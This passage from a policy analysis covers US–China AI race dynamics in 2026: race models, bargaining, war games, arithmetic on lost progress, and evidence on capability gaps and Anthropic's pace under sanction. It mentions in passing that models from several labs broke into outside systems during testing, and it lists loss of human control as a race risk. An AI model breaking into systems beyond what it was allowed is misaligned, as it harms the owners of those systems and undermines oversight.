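What each state knows about the other also matters. In one set of simulations, public knowledge of capabilities was safer than private knowledge when m was below about 6, and more dangerous when m was higher. When capabilities are public, a follower that is hopelessly behind learns that it should give up, but a close one learns that a little recklessness might be enough to win. Conflicts between states and their labs tend to make such information public. Once the June export order against Anthropic became public, foreign governments knew how seriously American officials took the company's newest models.

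A state acts on its beliefs about its rival, and those beliefs can be badly wrong. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders boasted of mass-producing long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build its own. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also model races in which the loser can cause a disaster, for example in a failed test. Each state then benefits less from its own caution, because the other's carelessness can still ruin both, so both spend less on safety. This version seems closer to AI in 2026, when models from several labs broke into outside systems during testing. It also makes a crackdown in the trailing country less reassuring, since the leader may become more careful while the follower becomes desperate.

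A model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, can reverse the result in the table. In it, states choose whether to deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. If enmity is only moderate, or the follower is weak, the follower waits unless it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous. If enmity is high and the follower is fairly capable, it deploys a risky version while it is behind, and the shared danger falls once it has caught up. In that case, slowing the leader could make the world safer. The results differ because the leader in *Racing to the Precipice* cuts its own safety just enough to make overtaking pointless, so it always finishes first and only its safety affects the danger.

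*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some support to the idea that falling behind makes a competitor take more risks. In the experiment, pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. Unsafe choices paid more immediately but raised the chance of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

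Behaviour hardly differed between maximums of 60 and 90 percent, although the researchers had predicted that a higher maximum would make people more careful. In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, people were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind, but this effect was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. The opponent's behaviour had a stronger effect: if the opponent had just made an unsafe choice, the odds of making one rose by 80 to 90 percent. The participants were playing for themselves, without a government or a board to answer to, but the experiment suggests that a rival may respond more to visible recklessness than to the size of the gap.

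### Would a rival stop too?

A government that stops its own lab might hope that the rival state will do the same. In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour slowing down if every competitor did, though Anthropic's Dario Amodei doubted that anyone could enforce a slowdown. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote them in *Racing to Ruin*. They model two firms that earn more as their technology improves, but pushing the frontier risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Once the danger is high enough compared with the gains, each firm wants to stop, provided the other does.

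Fudenberg and Koh note that their model of two racing firms may also fit the United States and China. If each firm can see immediately when the other has stopped, both stop by a definite point. If the news travels slowly, racing until disaster can become an equilibrium, because the firm that stops first loses ground for too long. A firm that thinks its rival will probably never stop also has no reason to stop. At middling levels of trust, slightly better monitoring can backfire by tempting each firm to wait for the other to stop first. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which analyses firms that can vary their speed, adds that two evenly matched competitors pause when they are only slightly beyond what safety research can handle, and race when they are far beyond it.

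None of the 2026 conflicts was a fair test of these ideas. The June order took two of Anthropic's models away from users for 18 days but did not stop the company from training new ones, so Chinese labs had no halt in development to copy.

### Bargaining abroad and at home

A lasting halt would probably need an agreement, and each government would have to get it accepted at home. The political scientist Robert Putnam described this problem in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) as a two-level game. Negotiators bargain with each other at one level, while at the other each has to satisfy the legislators, ministries, companies and voters who can block a deal. Putnam called the set of agreements these groups would accept a country's "win-set", and a deal is possible only where the two countries' win-sets overlap.

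Suppose the two governments are negotiating how long labs must test a model before releasing it. American interests would accept up to three months and Chinese interests would accept two to six, so they could agree on two to three months. If the American government's quarrel with a lab turns the industry and Congress against any new federal power over AI, the American limit might drop to one month, and no deal would be possible. If the quarrel instead weakens the labs' resistance, the limit might rise to five months, and the two governments could agree on anything from two to five.

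A small win-set (the range of deals that would win approval at home) can also help a negotiator, who can truthfully say that nobody at home would accept further concessions. A government that has visibly brought its labs under control can no longer cite their opposition as a reason to refuse.

Putnam distinguished between deliberately breaking an agreement and "involuntary defection", in which a government signs in good faith but cannot deliver. In Washington's case, involuntary defection is the greater worry. The Commerce Department shut down access to a model within hours, but its legal authority to do so is doubtful, and a court could take away the power the government would need to keep a promise to Beijing. The September safety accord does little to help because the companies' commitments are voluntary. Chinese courts are much less likely to interfere. But if Chinese officials can impose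 a rule on labs quickly, they can drop it just as quickly, so American negotiators would worry more about deliberate cheating.

The gap between the countries also affects which deals can last. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a deal in which a follower agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of winning are high, such a deal can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. A conflict that widens or narrows the gap could therefore make a previously possible deal unworkable.

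### A weak rival as a reason for caution

In *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in June 2023, Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued that the United States could regulate AI without losing to China. They put Chinese language models at least two or three years behind the best American ones. Chinese labs relied heavily on American research and faced strict political controls at home. In the race model's terms, Beijing's controls helped keep D large, which gave American labs time to be careful.

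DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and by December 2026 the lead had shrunk to a matter of months. If dropping all precautions saves ten months, a two-year lead lets the leader choose complete safety even against a bitter enemy, while a three-month lead allows a safety level of only 0.3. The investment crackdown of 2020–2022 had held back some Chinese companies, but it poorly predicted how their AI would develop. A state whose policy depends on a rival's mistakes needs a way to detect when those mistakes stop.

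Their conclusion has held up better than their forecast. Chinese labs caught up while they had to register their services and pass security assessments, so binding rules evidently do not cripple an AI industry. Critics can reply that those rules mostly govern the content of a model's output, and that Chinese labs caught up partly by training on the output of American models. Rules that delayed the training of the most capable systems might set an industry back much more.

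### Control of labs as reassurance

A government that visibly controls its labs might convince a rival that it will not misuse their technology. This extends an argument by Patell and Guest, who want the United States to show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They worry that a rival might start a preventive war because it expects to be helpless later. They look for promises that would harm the United States if broken, and for measures that would make such threats difficult or impossible to carry out. One option they list is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how a model should behave. A government could hardly offer that unless its labs cooperated or it could compel them.

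Patell and Guest identify two reasons why a rival might not believe such promises. The first is that a penalty that looks large today may be trivial to a country that has gained overwhelming power. The second is that intentions change, because a new president may have different aims and power can change the person who holds it. They think reassurance becomes more feasible if the rival is unsure whether AI could ever give a country such power, or whether the United States would want to use it, since a modest increase in confidence might be enough to prevent an attack.

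Control also has a drawback as a signal, because a government that can stop a lab from doing something dangerous can also make it do something dangerous. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow every lawful use of Claude, and punished the company for refusing to allow lethal autonomous warfare. A Chinese planner would be unlikely to find this reassuring, because the company's usage limits had been a small private check on American military power and the government showed that it would not tolerate one.

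The June order probably did no more to reassure Beijing. According to Reuters' sources in The Straits Times, Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Mythos could exploit software weaknesses and that Washington might use it against China. The order barred foreigners from the model and then restored access for selected American organisations. To Beijing, this would look more like a state taking control of a weapon than like restraint. A lab that refuses its government's demands and survives might reassure a rival more than a lab under firm state control, as long as the rival believes the refusal is real.

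### Fear of the rival as an argument against rules

Abiri thinks talk of a race persists because it is useful to companies that want freedom from oversight and to politicians who want a simple story. He cites a 2025 submission to the US government in which OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030. That year, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws said the US would lose to China without it. The House of Representatives passed the ban, but it never became law.

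Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a race could end with a rival overtaking the United States, with a war, or with humanity losing control of AI. They do not think China yet appears determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, American officials who loosen rules to stay ahead may start the race they fear.

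Chinese labs really are close behind, however, and an official can worry about that without serving the industry. The events of 2026 also complicate Abiri's account, because fear of the rival was a reason for new restrictions as well as an argument against them. President Trump postponed an order on AI oversight in May because it might weaken America's lead. A few weeks later, his administration cited the danger of foreign military intelligence when it restricted Anthropic's models. Beijing defended its travel limits and draft export controls on similar grounds. Rivalry seems to weaken rules that would slow a country's labs and strengthen rules that keep their technology at home. A lab can therefore face heavy state control in a country with very little safety regulation.

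### Did Beijing answer Washington?

China and the United States tightened controls on their AI companies in the same months, but the order of events is only weak evidence that each was responding to the other.

| 2026 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| February–March | Excludes Anthropic from military work | Summons the founders of Manus, who reportedly cannot leave |
| April–May | | Blocks Meta's purchase of Manus and widens travel limits on AI staff |
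| June | Restricts and then restores access to Anthropic's newest models | Tightens rules on overseas deals and discusses limits on foreign access to models |
| October | | Publishes draft export controls on AI |

Beijing was already keeping people and companies in China before the June order. In May, Chinese legal experts discussed a tiered system for open-source AI, according to The Straits Times. Basic tools would need only a simple filing, more advanced ones would face a security review, and the most sensitive models would either not be published or be offered only inside China. A journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary of the discussion, so the idea of restricting top models was circulating in official publications before Washington restricted Anthropic's.

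It is harder to tell whether the commerce ministry's meetings with labs were a response to the American order, because they began at about the same time. Reuters' sources mentioned fear of Mythos but did not call the talks a response to the order. The ministry later described its draft list as routine, but this is weak evidence against retaliation, since officials have reasons to deny it. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the draft as protecting tools that Beijing considers vital to its competition with Washington, which is a broader motive than answering one order.

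Beijing does not seem to have copied Washington's June order, which stopped foreigners from using two models online. The Chinese draft exempts online use and covers transfers of the technology. It looks more like the Biden administration's abandoned rule of January 2025, which also covered transfers of models and used the same threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. Chinese officials may have borrowed from that rule, or both governments may have chosen 10²⁶ because it is a convenient round number.

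The most likely explanation is that both governments were reacting to models good enough at hacking to be useful as weapons. The American order may still have made strict controls easier to defend inside the Chinese government, but nobody has reported evidence of that.

Chips are a clearer case of one government reacting to the other. Beijing held back purchases of Nvidia's H20 and H200 after Washington allowed their sale.

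There is little sign that American officials, in turn, copied China. The June order followed a report of a jailbreak, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic grew out of contract talks.

### Did a quarrel on one side speed up the other?

A rival could exploit a quarrel between a state and its lab by buying more chips, starting larger training runs or shortening its safety tests. There appears to be no public record of either country doing so for that reason.

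The Chinese models that came out soon after the Pentagon acted against Anthropic had already been trained by then. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, only weeks after the export order, so it must have made the important decisions about the model before the order. Chinese labs also had many other reasons to hurry, including competition with one another. When Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, said that China needed its own Mythos, he was responding to what the model could do. He would have had the same reason if Anthropic and the US government had been on good terms.

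Before Beijing had imposed most of its 2026 restrictions, the Pentagon was already telling its staff to move faster. Washington justified speed by pointing to how close China was, so a crackdown that slowed Chinese labs would have weakened that argument.

A proper test would compare each lab's plans, such as its chip orders, training start dates and time set aside for testing, before and after a foreign dispute. Labs keep most of this information secret. An effect could also take a year or more to appear, so the conflicts of 2026 may still prove to have changed a rival's plans.

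### What war games found

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games of *Intelligence Rising*, in which people act out an AI race, played between September 2020 and July 2024. There were usually four teams, representing the United States, China and technology companies from each country. Each turn, every team chose policies and divided its research effort, and could keep some of its decisions secret. The race ended when someone built AI that could transform society as deeply as farming or the steam engine had.

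Companies usually sided with their own governments. China and its company often acted as one team, even though the organisers had told them they were separate. American companies went behind their government's back much more often and wanted something in return for cooperating. They often argued with officials about autonomous weapons, and in quite a few games they agreed to build them in exchange for resources or favourable policies. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began similarly, but Anthropic did not give in.

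In the games, governments often tried to take control of AI companies near the end. Full nationalisation was common in China but rare in the United States, where officials more often formed partnerships that let the company decide whether to deploy its AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought nationalisation, especially when combined with an international agreement, gave the best chance of a good outcome because it left fewer parties to coordinate. But agreements to slow down were rare, and usually at least one important team cheated. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the leader before the leader could finish.

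The players were not much more cautious than the race models would predict. The organisers asked almost every winning team whether it wanted to delay deployment because of safety concerns, and none did. Players representing China took safety at least as seriously as those representing the United States, but Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that autocracies may worry less about disasters. Neither the players' behaviour nor that suggestion is evidence of how Chinese leaders would behave.

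The games have serious limits as evidence. The rules made nationalisation harder for the American team, which partly explains why it was rare. The organisers also designed the games so that companies' progress would outrun regulation unless governments acted early. Three people who helped to create the game also ran it, judged the results of players' decisions and co-wrote the study. They filled in reports after only 17 of the 43 games, and they mostly describe outcomes as "common" or "rare" without counting them.

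The players were mainly people already interested in AI risk. Of the 35 games that were not fully remote, 28 took place in Britain or the United States and none in China, so the Chinese side's moves reflect what mostly Western players imagined China would do. The organisers also did not vary how badly a government got on with its lab, so the games cannot show how a rival responds to such a conflict. They could if organisers ran the same scenario many times, with a public dispute between government and lab in half of the games, and included players who had worked in the Chinese government.

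## Does conflict slow AI or move it elsewhere?

How much a conflict slows AI depends on how much progress the targeted lab was making, how badly the conflict hurts it, and how much of the loss other labs make up. Nobody has measured all three for any recent case, but we can use simple arithmetic to estimate roughly how large the effects could be and whether they would show up in the available data.

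### The replacement arithmetic

Suppose a lab supplies a share w of the world's AI progress, and a conflict cuts its pace by a fraction d for T months. Before other labs react, the world loses w × d × T months of progress, where one month is what all labs together would normally achieve in that time. Domestic competitors then make up a fraction h of the loss and foreign ones a fraction a:

national loss = w × d × T × (1 − h)

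world loss = w × d × T × (1 − h − a)

shift in the gap = w × d × T × (1 − h + a)

The third line adds the foreign labs' gain to the national loss, because both move the rival country closer (or further ahead).

In an invented example, a lab that supplies 30 percent of progress works at half its usual pace for six months, which initially loses 0.3 × 0.5 × 6 = 0.9 months of progress. If domestic competitors make up 60 percent of that loss and foreign ones 20 percent, the country loses 0.36 months and the world loses 0.18, or about five days. The gap between the country and its foreign competitors shifts by 0.36 + 0.18 = 0.54 months, three times the world's loss. A conflict can therefore affect the race considerably while hardly changing how fast AI advances.

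The fractions can be below 0 or above 1. After the AT&T break-up of 1984, the extra patents in the company's fields were about ten times its successors' shortfall. If patents are a fair measure of progress, h was around 10 and the net effect was a large gain. The foreign fraction can be negative if foreign labs depend on distilling the leader's models. If a is −0.1 in the invented example, the world loses 0.45 months and the gap shifts by only 0.27 months.

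A restriction on a whole industry leaves no domestic competitor free to take over. Suppose that Chinese labs together supply 30 percent of progress and that chip restrictions slow them by only a tenth, but for 18 months. The initial loss is 0.3 × 0.1 × 18 = 0.54 months, and with h near zero the country bears nearly all of it. That is more than the 0.36 months lost when one lab worked at half pace, although no single lab would appear to have slowed much.

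The formulas leave out timing. A competitor may need months to put new staff and chips to use, so h probably starts low and rises. The formulas also treat lost progress as permanent, but a lab that resumes work may recover some of it by copying what others discovered in the meantime.

### If only the leading lab sets the frontier

The formulas treat progress as a pool to which every lab adds. This is reasonable for ideas and tools that spread between labs, but someone who wants the best model in existence cares only about the leader. In that case, a lab's share of progress does not matter, and its lead does:

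loss at the frontier = d × T or the lead over the next lab, whichever is smaller

If a conflict slows a hypothetical leading lab to half its usual pace for six months, the lab loses three months of progress. If the next lab is two months behind and keeps its usual pace, it catches up after four months, and by the end of the conflict the best model is two months less advanced than it would have been. If the next lab starts only half a month behind, the loss is half a month. If it starts four months behind, it never catches up, and the loss is the full three months. If the targeted lab was not leading, the conflict does not slow the frontier.

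Who loses from the conflict depends on whether the next-best lab is domestic or foreign. Suppose the leading lab's nearest domestic competitor is five months behind it and a foreign lab is two months behind. The country's best model then ends up three months behind where it would have been, and the world's best ends up two months behind. The country goes from leading by two months to trailing by one. In the pooled version, the same conflict set the country back by about eleven days.

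A conflict with one lab slows the frontier more when that lab leads alone than when its rivals are close behind. Epoch AI's list of record-holders among models that do not reason step by step before answering shows the record changing hands five times among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google between May 2024 and February 2025. A conflict with any one of them would have slowed that frontier little. But OpenAI was pulling ahead at the same time with models that do reason. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts by a pseudonymous writer, argues that for a while the industry's trend and OpenAI's trend were practically the same. A dispute that slowed OpenAI in those months would have slowed progress much more.

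In either version, the June 2026 export order against Anthropic could have done little direct damage. Even if it had stopped all the company's research, it could have delayed the frontier by at most 18 days. Assuming the company's share was 30 percent, the pooled loss would have been about five days before anyone made up for it. Any larger effect would have to come from investors, recruits and other labs acting on fear of another order.

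### The gap between the United States and China

If conflicts had large effects on national progress, the capability gap between American and Chinese models should widen or narrow after them. The longest series measuring this gap uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score and finds the last date when the best American score was no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the gap averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14 months.

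The index begins in January 2023, so it misses China's 2020–2022 tech crackdown. For 2026, the closest substitutes are measures of open-weight models, since nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. The table combines several measures, so small differences between its rows mean little.

| Date | Measured lag | Conflicts around that time |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–2022 | No comparable series | China's tech crackdown |
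| May 2024 | 14 months, just before a Chinese model passed GPT-4 | No major dispute with an AI lab |
| January 2025 | 130 days at the release of DeepSeek's R1 | Beijing's travel limits and chip guidance followed within months |
| December 2025 | More than 8 months | Beijing was discouraging purchases of Nvidia chips |
| January–May 2026 | 4 months on average, open-weight models | The Pentagon excluded Anthropic; Beijing blocked the sale of Manus |
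| July 2026 | 95 days at the release of Kimi K3 | The US order on Anthropic's models had just ended; China had widened its travel limits |
| October 2026 | 6 to 7 months, hacking ability only | China published draft export controls |
| November 4, 2026 | 64 days at the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights | Beijing was holding up large imports of Nvidia's H200 |
| December 3, 2026 | 93 days for the same model | The H200 limits and one designation of Anthropic remained in force |

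The figures in days come from Raschka. The December 2025 figure follows from Epoch AI's observation that no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released that April. That figure is the best hint in the series that Beijing's chip guidance held Chinese labs back, because it covers the months when DeepSeek's R2 failed to appear. It is only a hint because Washington was also restricting chips, and Epoch AI had found shortly beforehand that the best open-weight models were only three months behind on average. Over the following months, that average rose to just four months, or eight points on the index.

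The October figure is longer mainly because it measures something else. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its index of hacking ability, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses the institute's own tests and puts two slightly older Chinese models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. By AISI's measure, Chinese labs gained ground in hacking while their own government was restricting their chips and their travel.

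### Why the gap moves without any conflict

Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew by 29 days in the 29 days between November 4 and December 3 because no stronger open-weight model came out. A lag measured this way grows by a day each day until the next good release, then drops suddenly. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that models also rarely have identical scores, so an analyst has to compare the trailing model with the next one above it, the next one below it, or a smooth line through them all, and each choice gives a different lag.

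The measured gap depends just as much on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 8 to 10 months on those with private questions and 4 to 6 months on public ones. It found the smallest gap around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. But *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, used a different index and found the widest gap on record, 9.8 months, in December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3. Two reasonable methods put the smallest and largest gaps a month apart. A more optimistic study, which Caixin Global (2026) reported on in April, found near parity between American and Chinese models, although private AI investment was 23 times as large in the United States as in China.

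American companies' own decisions can also widen the gap. Chinese labs released no new flagship for more than two months after Kimi K3, while Anthropic and others were strengthening their defences against distillation. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports that many people in China took the lull as evidence that their labs depended on copying. 佘 disagrees, because Kimi K3.1 Pro cut the open-weight gap on one index from 12 points to 3 despite those defences. Blaming the lull on Beijing's chip guidance would require first ruling out the distillation defences and the ordinary timing of releases.

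A lab can also trail by months without any quarrel or chip embargo. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on December 3, almost twice Kimi's lag. Amazon is one of the world's largest buyers and designers of AI chips. Ergo's lag illustrates that strategy and skill can matter more than what a government allows.

### Anthropic's pace under sanction

The best evidence on how fast a targeted lab kept improving comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. They studied whether AI was speeding up the company's research, not how its disputes with the government affected it. But the period they analysed includes both the Pentagon's exclusion of the company and the June export order.

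METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. Even the lowest estimate means Anthropic did not slow down compared with its own past.

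That rules out the most alarming predictions about the designation, but Anthropic could still have slowed substantially. The year METR measured includes about five months before the designation and seven after it. If, hypothetically, Anthropic had run at 2.2 times its old pace for the first five months and 1.7 times for the next seven, the average would still be 1.9, even though the lab had lost almost a quarter of its speed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15, two weeks after the export order ended, had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. This makes a sharp slowdown in the spring less likely, though it does not show how fast Anthropic was moving in those months.

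The causes of the speed-up help explain why the government's measures did so little visible harm. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR roughly estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. The Pentagon could take away Anthropic's customers, but it could not stop Anthropic from using Claude in its own research. The June order briefly restricted that use for foreign employees. If METR is right about the role of AI, a longer order of that kind could do far more damage than a lost contract.

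Nostalgebraist offers a different explanation, that Anthropic may have made the same technical advance as OpenAI a year later. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason on a large scale, and Anthropic's roughly doubled only in late 2025. If this explanation is right, Anthropic's speed-up began for reasons unrelated to AI assistance or politics, and it could have hidden a loss caused by the government.

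Anthropic also had plenty of money. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that this spending was growing fourfold a year, against threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic told the court it might lose revenue in 2026, and the low end of its estimate, $2 billion, equals less than three weeks of that spending. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. A company growing that fast can lose a whole class of customers and still have more to spend than the year before.

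Outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A shortage of staff or money caused by the dispute might have been such a bottleneck, but the details were redacted. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, which could have provided the figure most obviously missing from the debate about conflict and safety.

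A faster pace also makes interruptions more damaging. At twice the old speed, a one-month delay prevents as much progress as a two-month delay did before. Future conflicts could therefore do more harm than those of 2026, even if they are no harsher and last no longer.

### Why a steady trend does not prove that conflict is harmless

The effects in the arithmetic are small compared with the noise in the data. The three Chinese launch lags in the table were 130, 95 and 64 days, which scatter by about a month around their average. Suppose that a conflict shifted the gap by 0.54 months, as in the first example. For the shift to stand out, it would have to be at least twice the standard error of the difference between the average lags before and after:

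releases needed on each side = 2 × (2 × scatter ÷ shift)² = 2 × (2 × 1 ÷ 0.54)² ≈ 27

Detecting an effect of this size would take 27 independent releases before the conflict and 27 after it, with nothing else changing in between. Yaroslavvb found that only 23 of 324 open-weight models had beaten every earlier open model, so even the field's whole history contains too few such releases.

Other changes have also been far larger than any a short conflict is likely to cause. The best score on Epoch AI's index began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024, roughly when labs turned to reasoning models, and a political effect of a few percent would be undetectable beside a change that large.

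Delays between cause and effect make the problem worse. A model released this month reflects chips ordered and people hired a year or more ago, so the damage from the 2026 disputes may not appear until 2027. The effects of losing people can last much longer, as they did in German science departments after 1933. An analyst who checks too early will miss these effects, but waiting makes them harder to separate from the effects of other events.

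There is also no good comparison group for Anthropic. OpenAI and Google both gained military work when the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, so comparing the companies would count the same contract twice, once as Anthropic's loss and once as a rival's gain. The study of China's crackdown has the same problem. Chinese labs are poor comparisons too, because they were under pressure from two governments and learned from American models.

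Governments also tend to quarrel with labs that are doing well, since a failing company has little that a state wants to control. Anthropic was growing faster than its competitors before the designation and would probably have kept doing so without it. Its continued success may hide losses that the designation caused. If officials act when a company is at its peak, the conflict can instead look more harmful than it was, because the company would have declined anyway.

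Finally, the gap measures only the difference between two countries. If conflicts at home delayed the United States and China by half a month each, the gap would not change, even though both had slowed down. This could easily have happened in 2026, when both governments were restricting their own labs. Detecting a worldwide slowdown would require estimating how fast the frontier would have moved without those restrictions.

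### The main cases compared

The table lists slowing or redistribution as shown only when records or a comparison group support it, and notes where the evidence covers just one lab or country. By that standard, none of the AI cases shows a slowdown, but several were too brief or are too recent to have produced one.

| Case | What the state restricted | How long | Who gained | What the evidence shows |
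|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's tech crackdown | Share listings, acquisitions and exclusive deals | About 18 months from November 2020 | Probably start-ups outside the consumer internet | Redistribution likely; no measured effect on AI |
| Beijing's chip guidance | Purchases of Nvidia chips | Since 2025 | Huawei and data centres abroad | A delay to DeepSeek's R2 is likely; national slowing is plausible but unmeasured |
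| Pentagon and Anthropic | Military and contractor use of Claude | Since March 2026, though a court blocked parts of it | OpenAI, Google and xAI | Redistribution of military work; no slowing |
| US export order | Foreigners' access to two Anthropic models | 18 days in June 2026 | Nobody identified | Neither |
| Beijing and Manus | The founders' travel and the sale to Meta | Since March 2026; the founders regained the company by September | Tencent and other investors | Redistribution of ownership; no slowing |
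| China's travel limits | Foreign trips by AI staff | Since 2025 | Possibly domestic labs | Neither so far |
| China Initiative | Scientists' undisclosed ties to China | November 2018 to February 2022 | Universities in China and other English-speaking countries | Redistribution of people; lower output in the United States, with the world total unknown |
| Nazi dismissals | University posts for Jewish and politically unwelcome scholars | From 1933 | American chemistry | Redistribution; lasting decline in the German departments |
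| Yandex | Control of the company and the terms of its sale | Mainly 2022 to 2024 | Nebius and Russian investors | Redistribution; any slowing is hard to separate from war and sanctions |
| Bell decree | AT&T's patent royalties and its entry into other industries | From 1956 | Start-ups outside telecommunications | A modest net gain in invention, so no slowing |
| AT&T break-up | Ownership of local telephone companies | From 1984 | Other telecommunications firms | Redistribution with a large net gain in patents; a possible loss of basic research |
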